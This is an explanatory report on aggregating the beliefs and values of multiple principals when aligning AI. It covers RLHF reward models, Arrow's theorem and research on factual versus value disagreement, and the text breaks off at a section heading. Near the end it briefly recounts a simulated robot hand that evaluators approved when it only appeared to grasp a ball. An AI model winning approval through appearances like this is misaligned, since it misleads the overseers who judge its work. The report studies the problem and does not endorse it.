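# Aggregating beliefs versus aggregating preferences when aligning AI to groups

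## What does an AI serving a group have to combine?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to what people intend and value. Most systems answer to more than one person. A chatbot serves a company and millions of users, and a hospital scheduling agent works for doctors, managers and patients. The people an AI acts for are its principals. When they disagree, the AI still has to do something, so somebody has to choose a rule for turning their views into one action. Economists and philosophers study such rules in social choice theory, mostly with elections and public policy in mind.

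The views that go into the rule can be beliefs, values or preferences. A belief is how likely a person thinks a factual claim is. A value, or utility, is how good or bad a person considers an outcome, apart from how likely it is. A preference is a ranking of options, such as answering a question over refusing it, that a person forms from beliefs and values together. Different theories cover different inputs: preference aggregation for rankings, opinion pooling for probabilities, and judgment aggregation for yes/no judgments on logically connected claims. A developer who collects only preferences has already chosen preference aggregation, perhaps without noticing the choice.

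### How beliefs and values make a preference

The standard account of the mixing is expected utility theory. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(o) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o) is the probability that act A leads to o, and U(o) is the utility of o. On this theory, a rational person picks the act with the highest total.

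The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The walker thinks rain is 60% likely and assigns utility 5 to being dry but encumbered, 0 to being wet, and 10 to being dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the three outcomes would keep the same order, but taking the umbrella would be worth 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker would leave it. The walker would also leave it with the original utilities if rain seemed only 40% likely, since leaving it would then be worth 6. A neighbour who sees the walker set out without an umbrella therefore cannot tell whether the walker's utilities or beliefs changed.

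The theory is often wrong about how people actually choose, according to the same entry. This section uses it only to write down what a person thinks will happen and what the person cares about as two separate numbers.

### Ana, Ben and Cal

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant how to come off a prescription drug without seeing a doctor. A good answer would help most people who ask but hurt a few. Three principals have a say in what the assistant does. All three value the benefit of answering at 1 and refusing at 0. For each principal, the expected harm of answering is w × p, where p is the probability they assign to harm and w is the weight they give that harm if it occurs. Each wants the assistant to answer when w × p is below 1.

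| | Weight on harm (w) | Believed chance of harm (p) | Expected harm (w × p) | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Answer |
| Ben | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | Refuse |
| Cal | 40 | 0.05 | 2 | Refuse |

Ana and Ben care about harm equally but disagree about a fact, while Ana and Cal agree on the fact but disagree about how much the harm matters. Ben and Cal differ on both but want the same thing equally strongly, because answering has a net value of −1 for each. A survey of what they want and how strongly they want it would therefore not distinguish them.

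A convincing study that puts the chance of harm at 5% would lead Ben to agree with Ana, but it wouldn't sway Cal, who already believes that figure and would want an answer only if the chance fell below 2.5%.

The table simplifies by setting the benefit at 1 for everybody. This is unproblematic for each person's w, which compares harm with benefit on that person's own scale. But comparing Cal's 40 with Ben's 10 assumes that a unit of utility means the same for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nothing justifies this assumption if utilities only represent each person's own preferences. Any method that adds up utilities across people has to make it, while a plain vote avoids it by ignoring the magnitudes.

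### Pooling the preferences or pooling what went into them

A group can combine the three finished preferences, which economists call ex ante aggregation. If the group takes a majority vote, the assistant refuses, two to one. If the group averages the expected harms instead, it gets (0.5 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1.5, which is more than the benefit of 1, so the assistant again refuses.

The group can instead settle on one probability and one weight, then decide what to do (ex post aggregation). The average probability is 0.1 and the average weight is 20, so the expected harm is 2. The assistant still refuses, but the figure is different because an average of products is not in general the product of the averages. This difference can change the decision. If all three members put the benefit of answering at 1.75, the assistant would answer if it averaged their expected harms (1.5 is less than 1.75) but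 refuse if it averaged the probabilities and weights first. The group could also take a majority vote on the probability and another on the weight, in which case the assistant would answer even in the original case.

So the same three people with the same opinions can get a different outcome depending on the order of operations. The second route also needs p and w for each person, while the first needs only the option each person favours, which is about all that the most common alignment method collects.

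### What an AI learns from the three of them

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model produces several responses to a prompt and human annotators mark which of two they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those marks by giving every response a numerical score. Finally they adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The reward model typically rests on the Bradley–Terry formula. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, write it as

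P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

where r is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance that an annotator prefers either response, and the chance rises towards certainty as the gap grows.

Suppose three annotators compare an answer with a refusal. Ana prefers the answer, while Ben and Cal prefer the refusal. A reward model that is free to fit this pair will give the refusal a score about 0.69 higher, because σ(0.69) is about two thirds. Each record contains only the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, so the data don't include the fact that Ben was worried about a probability and Cal about a harm. If Cal were replaced by a second Ben, the dataset and the reward model would be the same. Yet a single good study of that probability would make the group with two Bens unanimous for answering, while in the original group Cal would still prefer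 the refusal.

Developers lose this distinction because they treat both kinds of disagreement as noise. Halpern and colleagues describe the usual view, in which annotators are interchangeable and their conflicting labels are noisy readings of one common truth. This model has some merit for Ana and Ben, because the advice has some actual probability of hurting someone and at least one of them has it wrong. But it fits Ana and Cal badly, because measuring the drug's effects would not show which of them weighs harm correctly.

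The survey describes a different gap in the data, which arises when each annotator makes only one comparison. A population that is indifferent between two responses then produces the same data as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, so the data don't show how much people care. But even the richer models in the survey give each annotator one hidden score per response, with p and w already multiplied together. A developer who learned these scores perfectly would know only that Ben and Cal both score answering at −1.

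### What social choice theory brought to alignment

Researchers applied voting theory to machine ethics before chatbots were common, including in papers from 2017, 2018 and 2020. The argument that it should guide the training of language models developed at a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) drew on those discussions to argue that RLHF already combines different people's preferences, but opaquely, and that developers should deliberately choose the rule for combining them. The view has since spread. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes modern alignment pipelines as preference aggregation systems at their core, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) criticises RLHF for largely sidestepping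 the question of how to reconcile divergent preferences. Researchers have also found that, under idealised conditions, fitting a reward model resembles the Borda count, a classic voting rule.

Conitzer and colleagues note that a group can combine judgments about propositions and subjective probabilities as well as preferences. One of their arguments for consulting many people is that voting can help settle questions of fact. But the proposals they work out in detail use rankings or ratings of responses as input, as most of the later work does.

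The most basic standard test of a rule for combining rankings is the Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded modern social choice theory, thought it "not debatable" except under a philosophy of "systematically denying people whatever they want". In RLHF, the principle requires the reward model to score one response above another whenever every annotator prefers it. The principle is less safe than it looks when people agree on an option because they hold conflicting beliefs about what it will do.

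Arrow's 1951 theorem concerns what happens when several modest demands like this one must all be met. Suppose the assistant has a third option, a guarded reply that gives general information but leaves out the schedule for cutting the dose. Ana ranks the full answer first, then the guarded reply, then refusal. Ben ranks the guarded reply first, then refusal, then the full answer. Cal ranks refusal first, then the full answer, and puts the guarded reply last, expecting people to fill the gaps by guessing. In pairwise majority votes, the full answer beats the guarded reply, the guarded reply beats refusal, and refusal beats the full answer. The group's preference is circular even though each person's ranking is coherent, a pattern the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

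Arrow showed that the trouble does not lie with majority voting in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), sets out five conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always yields a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
- It obeys the Pareto principle.
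- There is no dictator, meaning no one person whose strict preferences always become the group's.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

No rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting works if the only options are answering and refusing, but in practice a chatbot always has more than two possible replies.

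An AI can still serve a group, but its designers must give up one of the conditions. Conitzer and colleagues report that the last one is the usual choice. Many sensible voting rules then become available, but they disagree with each other. In their example, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known rules each pick a different winner from the same ballots.

The aggregation rule in Arrow's theorem also receives only rankings, because Arrow doubted that anyone could meaningfully compare the strength of different people's preferences. The framework contains no probabilities either. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, remarks that preference aggregation in Arrow's style ignores uncertainty, whereas expected-utility preferences over uncertain options indirectly encode people's beliefs as well as their values. In Arrow's setting, Ben and Cal are simply two voters on the same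 side of the choice between answering and refusing.

### Doubts about preferences as the target

Some philosophers think this approach starts from the wrong place. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several things an AI might align with, including a person's instructions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. One objection Gabriel raises to revealed preferences is that people sometimes choose what harms them because they don't know it will. Informed preferences, the ones a person would have if rational and well informed, are meant to fix this. If the true chance of harm is 5%, Ben's informed preference is for an answer and Cal's is still for a refusal, which seems right. But whoever works out these informed preferences must first decide what the facts are, and Ana and Ben disagree about the facts.

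In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the dominant approach "preferentist" and object that a preference only ranks two options, without giving the reasons for the ranking. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and what they want as a means to an end changes when their beliefs about the world change. A system that learns only the ranking will therefore extend it badly to new cases. They would rather align an AI with standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. They add in a footnote that economist John Harsanyi's theorem, which alignment researchers usually cite in favour of summing people's utilities, requires everyone to have the same beliefs.

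They also argue that RLHF already does roughly this. Annotators mostly judge responses against a standard, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or truthfulness, rather than report what they want for themselves. This seems a fair description of the practice, but these judgments still mix beliefs with values. If a developer asks Ben and Cal whether the advice about the drug is too harmful to give, both will say yes, Ben because he expects the harm to happen more often and Cal because he minds it more.

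## How much disagreement about values is disagreement about facts?

Ana and Ben would agree about the drug question if they accepted the same study of the drug's risks, but Ana and Cal would still disagree. This suggests testing any dispute by asking whether it would continue if both sides accepted the same facts. A disagreement that would disappear is factual, even if it sounds moral, while one that would continue unchanged is about values. Most real disputes probably involve both.

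Researchers can't directly test how much disagreement about values is disagreement about facts, because they can't get two people to accept all the same facts. Instead, some measure beliefs and values separately and compare how well each predicts the policies people favour. Others correct one belief and check whether the person's preference changes.

Correcting one belief can fail to reveal a real factual disagreement. Suppose a fourth principal, Dora, puts the chance of harm at 0.2, like Ben, and the weight on harm at 40, like Cal. Dora's expected harm is 8, so Dora wants a refusal. If a study convinces Dora that the chance is 0.05, the expected harm falls to 2, but this still exceeds the benefit of 1, so Dora's vote doesn't change. An experimenter who records only the vote will conclude that facts don't matter to Dora. Yet Dora's belief differs from Ana's by a factor of four, and so does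 Dora's weight. In a large sample, some people will be close enough to the threshold to switch, so a null result is still evidence against a factual disagreement, but weaker evidence than it appears.

### Do liberals and conservatives see different victims?

The psychologist Kurt Gray and colleagues argue that liberals and conservatives share one moral concern, preventing harm, but disagree about who is likely to suffer it. According to the rival moral foundations theory, conservatives also have separate concerns for loyalty, authority and purity that matter less to liberals. If Gray's group is right, much apparent disagreement about values is disagreement about who the victims are. Their research covers 12 studies with more than 6,000 participants, according to the University at Buffalo (2026), where one of the researchers works.

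The most useful numbers come from *Moral Disagreement across Politics*, an early draft of this work. Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues asked 400 Americans how vulnerable six targets are: illegal immigrants, gay people, the environment, state troopers, the American flag and the Bible. Participants rated each from 1 to 5 on three statements, such as "especially vulnerable to being harmed". They also judged how immoral it was to mistreat each target in a short scenario, such as a florist refusing to work with a gay couple or students burning a flag.

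Conservatives condemned the three scenarios about immigrants, gay people and the environment less than liberals did, with a standardised regression coefficient of −0.47. When the researchers added the vulnerability ratings to the model, the coefficient shrank to −0.29. For the three scenarios that conservatives condemned more, the coefficient fell from 0.39 to 0.26. Differences in perceived vulnerability therefore statistically account for 38% of the political difference in the first set and 33% in the second.

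*New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* (Dolan, 2026) reports that vulnerability ratings from 484 participants predicted their positions on environmental issues and marginalised groups much better than moral foundations did. People at both political extremes also ranked the groups' vulnerability similarly, placing immigrants and transgender people above police officers and chief executives, but they disagreed about the size of the gap.

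In the University at Buffalo's *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026), Goya-Tocchetto concludes that disagreement comes from these assumptions "rather than fundamentally different moral values". That goes further than the evidence. Most of the political difference in the 400-person study remained after the researchers accounted for vulnerability, and it isn't clear that vulnerability is a factual matter.

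The flag and the Bible show the difficulty. In a further study, 396 people gave these two objects an average vulnerability score of 2.38, compared with 1.36 for a frying pan and a block of concrete, and 4.60 for a baby and a five-year-old. Conservatives rated the flag and the Bible as more vulnerable than liberals did. Womick and colleagues argue that these ratings reflect a sincere perception of harm, partly because some people see the objects as in some sense alive. They may be right, but no study could get the two sides to agree, because they already agree on what physically happens when a flag burns.

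Claims about immigrants and police officers are easier to check, because researchers can count assaults. But one of the three statements is about "mistreatment", and anyone who calls a detention mistreatment has already judged it to be wrong.

The group also ran an experiment, reported by Dolan, in which 506 participants read about a wealthy executive who refused to give money to a homeless person. Those who first wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable judged the refusal less immoral, and those who wrote about the homeless person's vulnerability judged it more immoral. This is good evidence that thinking about a victim changes moral judgment. But the participants learned no new facts about either person, and thinking about someone's vulnerability could just as easily change how much they minded the harm as how likely they thought it was.

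Factual beliefs about vulnerability therefore probably account for less than 33–38% of the difference. Other factual beliefs, which the study didn't measure, could account for more of it.

### Economists who disagree about policy

Economists are a better test in one respect, because they have thought hard about the relevant facts. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that differences over policy usually come from different judgments about how the economy works. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998) tested this in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* by surveying specialists at 40 leading US universities, and 65 labour economists and 69 public-finance economists replied.

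Each economist rated six or seven policy proposals from "strongly oppose" to "strongly favor". They also estimated relevant quantities, such as how much teenage employment falls when the minimum wage rises by 10%, and answered four questions about values, covering redistribution, efficiency versus equity, and individual versus social responsibility.

The economists' policy views correlated much more strongly with their values than with their estimates. Among labour economists, the median correlation with policy views was 0.53 for value answers and 0.18 for estimates. Among public-finance economists, the figures were 0.35 and 0.13. The correlations with estimates were barely higher when the researchers kept only pairs in which the estimate should matter according to economic theory.

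The averages hide large differences between issues. This table shows how much of the variation in economists' views on four proposals the researchers could account for using values alone, the relevant estimates alone, and both.

| Proposal | Values only | Estimates only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 51% | 3% | 51% |
| End affirmative action | 28% | 20% | 36% |
| Expand tax-favoured retirement accounts | 19% | 18% | 31% |
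| Fund schools from the state rather than locally | 11% | 24% | 27% |

Fuchs and colleagues found that once they accounted for economists' values, estimates of job losses did not help predict views on the minimum wage. Beliefs about test scores, however, predicted views on school funding better than values did. Cases like school funding were the exception, and for most of the 13 proposals the researchers could not detect any effect of economists' estimates on their views.

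This comparison somewhat understates the importance of beliefs, because they were measured with more noise than values were. The researchers added the four value answers into one index, which averages out some of the noise in each, while an estimate was often a single answer to a question that economists could read in different ways. Even "what share of wealth does the richest 1% own?" was ambiguous, because some respondents might count pensions and others might not.

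The value questions also resemble policy questions. Someone who thinks redistribution badly damages the economy may say they care little for equality for that reason. Fuchs and colleagues considered this objection and weren't persuaded. They note that the value answers correlated strongly with each other and with policy views, while views on different policies correlated much less with each other. To them, the value answers therefore don't look like just summaries of policy views. But they admit they found it hard to devise a test that would settle the matter.

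### Efficiency and fairness in views on tax

Stantcheva (2021), in *Understanding Tax Policy*, asked the general public similar questions. About 2,800 Americans answered a survey on income tax and about 2,400 answered one on the estate tax, which applies to wealth left at death. Stantcheva used a statistical method called a Gelbach decomposition to divide the gap between Republicans and Democrats among several overlapping factors. The table below shows the results for income tax. This report added the last column, based on the survey questions.

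| Reason Republicans support progressive income tax less | Share of the gap | Fact or value? |
|---|---|---|
| They trust government less | 23% | Mixed |
| They do not see inequality as a serious problem | 21% | Mixed |
| They think high earners are entitled to their income | 21% | Value |
| They think lower taxes at the top benefit everybody | 8% | Fact |
| They think higher taxes hurt the economy | 7% | Fact |
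| Unexplained | 18% | Unknown |

The two plainly factual beliefs account for 15% of the gap. Two other measures mix factual beliefs with values. The measure of trust in government covers both how far people trust the government and how much they think it should do, and the inequality measure combines how much inequality people think there is with how much they mind it. If both were entirely factual, the factual share would rise to 59%. Stantcheva reads the results as showing that values and views of government matter most, which is reasonable, but the decomposition doesn't show how much of the disagreement about government is factual.

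For the estate tax, the belief that higher taxes hurt the economy explains only 4% of the gap, while fairness concerns explain more than half.

The parties disagree widely about efficiency, even though their views on it account for only a small share of their disagreement about tax policy. Among people who had seen no instructional material, 52% of Republicans thought that higher taxes on high incomes would hurt the economy, compared with 15% of Democrats.

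Stantcheva also tested this in an experiment with short instructional videos. One explained how income tax can discourage work and business. It raised the share of viewers who thought taxing high incomes hurts the economy from 31%, the level in the group that saw no video, to 45%, but had no significant effect on their policy views. A second video showed how unequal incomes are and explained how progressive taxes reduce the inequality. It raised support for progressive taxation by about 23% of the gap between the parties. People who saw both videos also became more supportive.

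The efficiency video listed possible costs without giving their size, so viewers may have assumed the costs were too small to matter. The results therefore don't establish that people care more about distribution than about efficiency. The successful video combined facts about incomes with the argument that an extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two changed people's minds.

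### Why corrected facts often change little

The best-known experiments of this kind are about immigration. The political scientist John Sides, writing for Good Authority, describes a survey in which Americans guessed that 28% of the population was foreign-born, when the true figure was 12%. We might expect people who learned the true figure to worry less about immigration.

*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven survey experiments conducted over 11 years. Telling people the correct size of the immigrant population lowered their estimates but did little to change their attitudes to immigration. The paper suggests that people may overestimate the number of immigrants because they dislike immigration, rather than the other way round.

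Another explanation is that the experimenters corrected the wrong fact. Telling Ben how many people take the drug would not change his mind, because he is worried about the chance of harm. The number of immigrants may likewise be irrelevant to someone who worries about wages or crime.

There is some support for the idea that disagreement about values is partly disagreement about facts. N-IUSSP's *Does information change attitudes toward immigrants* summarises experiments in which people learned about the characteristics of immigrants as well as their number. Four weeks later, these participants still had a more positive opinion of immigrants and were more willing to admit more of them legally, though their policy views on undocumented immigrants had not changed. Information about numbers alone had no significant effect. *Immigration Is Difficult* reports that explaining how hard it is to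 immigrate legally is a more promising way to change policy views than disputing people's beliefs about immigration's effects or numbers.

As Stantcheva notes, Kuziemko and colleagues found in 2015 that support for the estate tax rose sharply when people learned that only one household in 1,000 pays it. So facts can change policy views, but apparently only when they bear on something people already care about.

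People can also keep their preference by changing their standard. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2025) gave Americans correct information about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare, and attitudes again moved little. Rovelo and colleagues found suggestive evidence that people instead changed their view of what was acceptable in an immigrant, so that the new figure still counted against immigration.

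In the drug example, Ben would be adjusting his values to protect his conclusion if he accepted that the chance of harm was 5%, then decided that 5% was too high. To keep preferring a refusal, he would have to raise the weight on harm from 10 to more than 20. The test at the start of this section assumes that values stay fixed while beliefs change, so it has no clear answer if people adjust their values in this way.

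### When values shape beliefs

Values can also influence beliefs about facts. In *What Dilemma?* (2013), the psychologists Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto had people read essays about whether capital punishment is right or wrong in itself. The essays contained no information about its benefits or drawbacks, but they changed readers' beliefs about both. In their other studies, the more immoral people considered an act in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected it to do, and very few people seem to think an act is both deeply wrong and effective.

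This makes the earlier percentages harder to interpret. If Republicans believe that high taxes hurt the economy partly because they consider those taxes unfair, some of the 15% that looks factual is really a difference in values. Stantcheva warns that people may form factual beliefs to fit their policy views. Fuchs and colleagues found a hint of this among economists. In the labour survey, 30% of the correlations between values and estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about 5% expected by chance. They note that the estimates may instead have influenced the values.

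Research on cultural cognition, the tendency to form factual beliefs that fit the values of one's group, suggests how differences in values could lead to disagreements about facts. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman described fictional scientists with excellent credentials to 1,500 Americans, varying what each scientist had concluded about climate change, nuclear waste or the carrying of concealed handguns. People were much more likely to regard a scientist as an expert when the conclusion suited their own cultural outlook. So two people who both want to follow the experts may still form different factual beliefs, because they disagree about who the experts are.

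However, people may not believe everything they say in surveys. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) paid some respondents small sums for correct answers to questions on which Democrats and Republicans usually differ, such as how the economy did under a particular president. The payments cut the gap between the parties by more than half. When the researchers also paid people for saying they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80%. Many respondents had apparently been answering to show support for their party.

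The two findings call for different remedies. If people sincerely believe what suits their values, better evidence may not change their minds. If they are just giving answers that support their side, a small reward for accuracy makes them answer more honestly, often by admitting they don't know. Either way, an unpaid survey is likely to overstate how far apart people's beliefs are on politically charged questions.

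### A factual dispute that discussion did not settle

Disagreement about whether AI will cause a catastrophe is much closer to a purely factual dispute. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with very different views. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong records, gave 0.12%.

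Presumably neither side wants humanity to die out, and by the test above, their disagreement about the probability is factual. Yet after weeks of discussion neither group had moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. They expected one of the best of these to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap.

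The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. When asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of very bad outcomes, the concerned group gave a median probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. Some of the original disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon things could go wrong.

A disagreement can be entirely factual and still last for decades. An AI that has to act on behalf of both groups this year still faces the dispute, even if it recognizes that the dispute is factual. But because the dispute is factual, one side's probability will turn out to have been the better guide.

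### What annotators disagree about

None of these studies asked people to compare AI responses. Studies that did have mostly sorted disagreements by something other than whether they concern facts or values. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined cases where annotators preferred different responses and found ten sources of disagreement in four classes: unclear prompts, response style, refusals and annotation errors. They concluded that most of the disagreements were not the random noise assumed in standard reward modeling.

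That is a useful result, but the classes don't separate beliefs from values. Ben and Cal would both fall under "refusals", although their reasons differ.

A newer study, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026), comes closer to the distinction, though it concerns social media posts rather than AI responses. It analysed 20,148 posts, each of which three annotators had labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on almost half of the posts in the training data. On 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test data (42.6%), they split only between "hate speech" and "offensive", which means all three thought the post was bad but disagreed about how bad.

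Annotators also highlighted the words that led them to their label, which allows a rough version of the same-facts test. On these 405 posts, Muhumuza and colleagues compared pairs of annotators who chose different labels. In 58.2% of the pairs, the words both annotators highlighted made up more than half of all the words either highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. If two people point to the same evidence and still choose different labels, they probably have different thresholds for applying the labels.

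This evidence supports only a probable conclusion. Two annotators can highlight the same slur and still disagree about whether the writer was joking, which is a factual question. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to separate different standards from noise. In the other 57.4% of disputed posts, at least one annotator thought the post was normal, which could reflect a different standard or a different understanding of what the post meant.

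### Disagreement about which facts matter

Some disputes are hard to classify as being about either facts or values. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that facts can't settle some disagreements between reasonable people because those disagreements are partly "about which facts matter and how". They state this as a philosophical position and do not test it.

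Suppose Ana and Cal agree on every figure about the drug, including how many users will find worse advice elsewhere if the assistant refuses. Ana thinks that number is a strong reason to answer. Cal thinks it is irrelevant, because the assistant is responsible only for harm that its own advice causes. Both could cite facts to support their positions, even though they don't disagree about any of those facts.

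Expected utility theory can represent this as a difference in values, since Cal gives no weight to harm from advice found elsewhere. It is also a difference in values under the same-facts test, because the disagreement remains when people accept the same facts. But a transcript of the argument would look factual, so a developer who classified disputes by subject matter would misclassify this one. The minimum wage results fit this pattern, since the economists gave different estimates of job losses, but the estimates did not help explain who supported an increase.

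### How much can one call factual?

Estimates of how much conflict involves factual beliefs vary too much by issue to support a single percentage. On US income tax, between 15% and 59% of the party gap involves factual beliefs, and people may have adopted some of those beliefs because they suited their values. The figure would be close to zero for the minimum wage, at least for the one estimate that Fuchs and colleagues measured, and close to 100% for disagreement about the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100.

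Even the tax figure measures the gap between two party averages. It doesn't explain why two Democrats disagree with each other, and a chatbot's principals will often differ in ways that have little to do with party. Nearly all of the evidence is also American.

The published studies give developers no reliable way to guess whether a particular disagreement among annotators is about facts or values, so developers would have to find out case by case, if the data allow it at all.

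## Can beliefs and values be told apart in the data an AI learns from?

Ben and Cal both put the expected harm of answering, w × p, at 2. Ben's figure comes from 10 × 0.2 and Cal's from 40 × 0.05, but a comparison of responses doesn't show this difference.

More comparisons of the same kind don't help. Suppose a developer makes the answer steadily more useful and finds that both people start to want it when its benefit reaches 2. If both believed a riskier answer was twice as likely to cause harm, they would switch at 4. The developer then knows the exact product of each person's weight and probability, but a weight of 20 and a probability of 0.1 would fit just as well. Economists call this an identification problem because several sets of hidden quantities would produce the same data.

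Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the general version. Let μ(s) be the probability a person assigns to a state of the world s, and let u_s be the person's utility function in that state. Pick any other probabilities μ̃(s), none of them zero, and rescale the utilities:

ũ_s = (μ(s) / μ̃(s)) × u_s

Probability times utility stays the same in every state, so every option keeps its expected utility and the person makes the same choices. When Ben's probability of harm is lowered from 0.2 to 0.05, the formula multiplies his utilities in the harmful state by 4, which turns his weight of 10 into Cal's 40. The formula also rescales the benefit in each state, but the expected benefit stays at 1.

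### Why bets don't settle it

Bets could separate people's beliefs from their values if money is worth the same to them whatever happens. In that case, Ben should pay up to $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if the user comes to harm, and Cal should pay up to $5. But money may be worth more or less to them when somebody gets hurt, which economists call state-dependent utility.

Tsakas gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. She values money more if he recovers, because they can enjoy it together. Suppose she is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think recovery is 90% likely. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her when he recovers, she must think it is 82% likely. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory derives probabilities from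 choices, conceded in a letter that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". The usual response is to assume that utility doesn't depend on the state of the world, but as *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out, choices alone can't confirm this even when they are consistent with it.

So the researcher needs another kind of data. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, showed that a researcher can derive both probabilities and utilities by also asking what people would prefer under a hypothetical set of probabilities. In the drug example, the developer would ask how useful the answer would have to be if the chance of harm were 5%. Ben would say 0.5, so his weight is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. Cal would say 2, so his weight is 40. Dividing the original product of 2 by these weights gives their actual probabilities,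 0.2 and 0.05.

*On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* notes that the researcher picks the hypothetical probabilities in this method arbitrarily, and that the 1983 axioms therefore don't guarantee a unique answer. A developer could at least repeat the question with several probabilities and check whether the answers imply the same weight.

Tsakas's own solution is to have the wife bet on something other than her husband's recovery. Suppose he is in a drug trial and she knows that he had a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which one he got. She can then bet on which he got, with the bet cancelled unless he recovers, and money is worth the same to her whether it was the drug or the placebo. Say these bets show that she would think it 60% likely he got the drug if he recovers, and a matching set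 of bets gives 30% if he doesn't. Those figures fit the known 50% only if she thinks recovery is two-thirds likely. The method still assumes that she doesn't care about the treatment once she knows the outcome, but that is much easier to believe than that her husband's health doesn't affect what money is worth to her.

### When people also make mistakes

Ben and Cal act sensibly on their beliefs and values, but real people forget things, plan badly and have biases, so a developer has more hidden quantities to infer. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a goal plus a "planner" that turns the goal into behavior, with whatever mistakes the person makes. They prove that any goal can fit any behavior, given a suitable planner.

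The proof is trivial, since a planner could ignore the goal and always produce the observed behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest by this measure, so they can't be dismissed as contrived. For example, the person might want nothing and act from fixed habit, want to do exactly what they do, or want the reverse and fail every time. A programmer could construct each of these from the behavior in a few lines of code. Likewise, Ben may refuse because he wants to avoid harm and reasons well, but it is about equally simple to suppose that he wants to cause harm and always picks the wrong means.

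They conclude that a system needs some "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, and that it can't learn these from behavior. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, and they argue but don't prove that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. The argument also describes a worst case. Standard reward models already assume that people tend to choose what they value, which rules out the Ben who wants to cause harm but doesn't separate the ordinary Ben from Cal.

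Stronger assumptions make it possible to tell beliefs and values apart. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider people who compare short clips of an agent's behavior. They assume that a person scores a clip by adding up the rewards in it, then adding a guess at the rewards that will follow. If two clips end in the same place, the guess is the same for both and cancels out, so the choice depends only on the rewards along the way. They prove that one can recover a person's goals from such choices even when the guesses are wrong, provided that a reward function can express those goals.

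For the drug question, this would mean showing annotators what happened to the user. If they see only the reply, their preferences depend entirely on their guesses about whether it harmed the user.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead assume that the developer knows what the evaluator believes. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. A developer who knew about this mistake could infer that the evaluators meant to reward grasping. In the same way, a developer who knew that Ben puts the chance of harm at 0.2 could work out his weight by division. Lang and Forré show mathematically when this inference gives a unique answer, and suggest using AI models to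 approximate people's beliefs. They haven't tested the idea, and the main difficulty is finding out what people believe.

### What annotators believe about the AI

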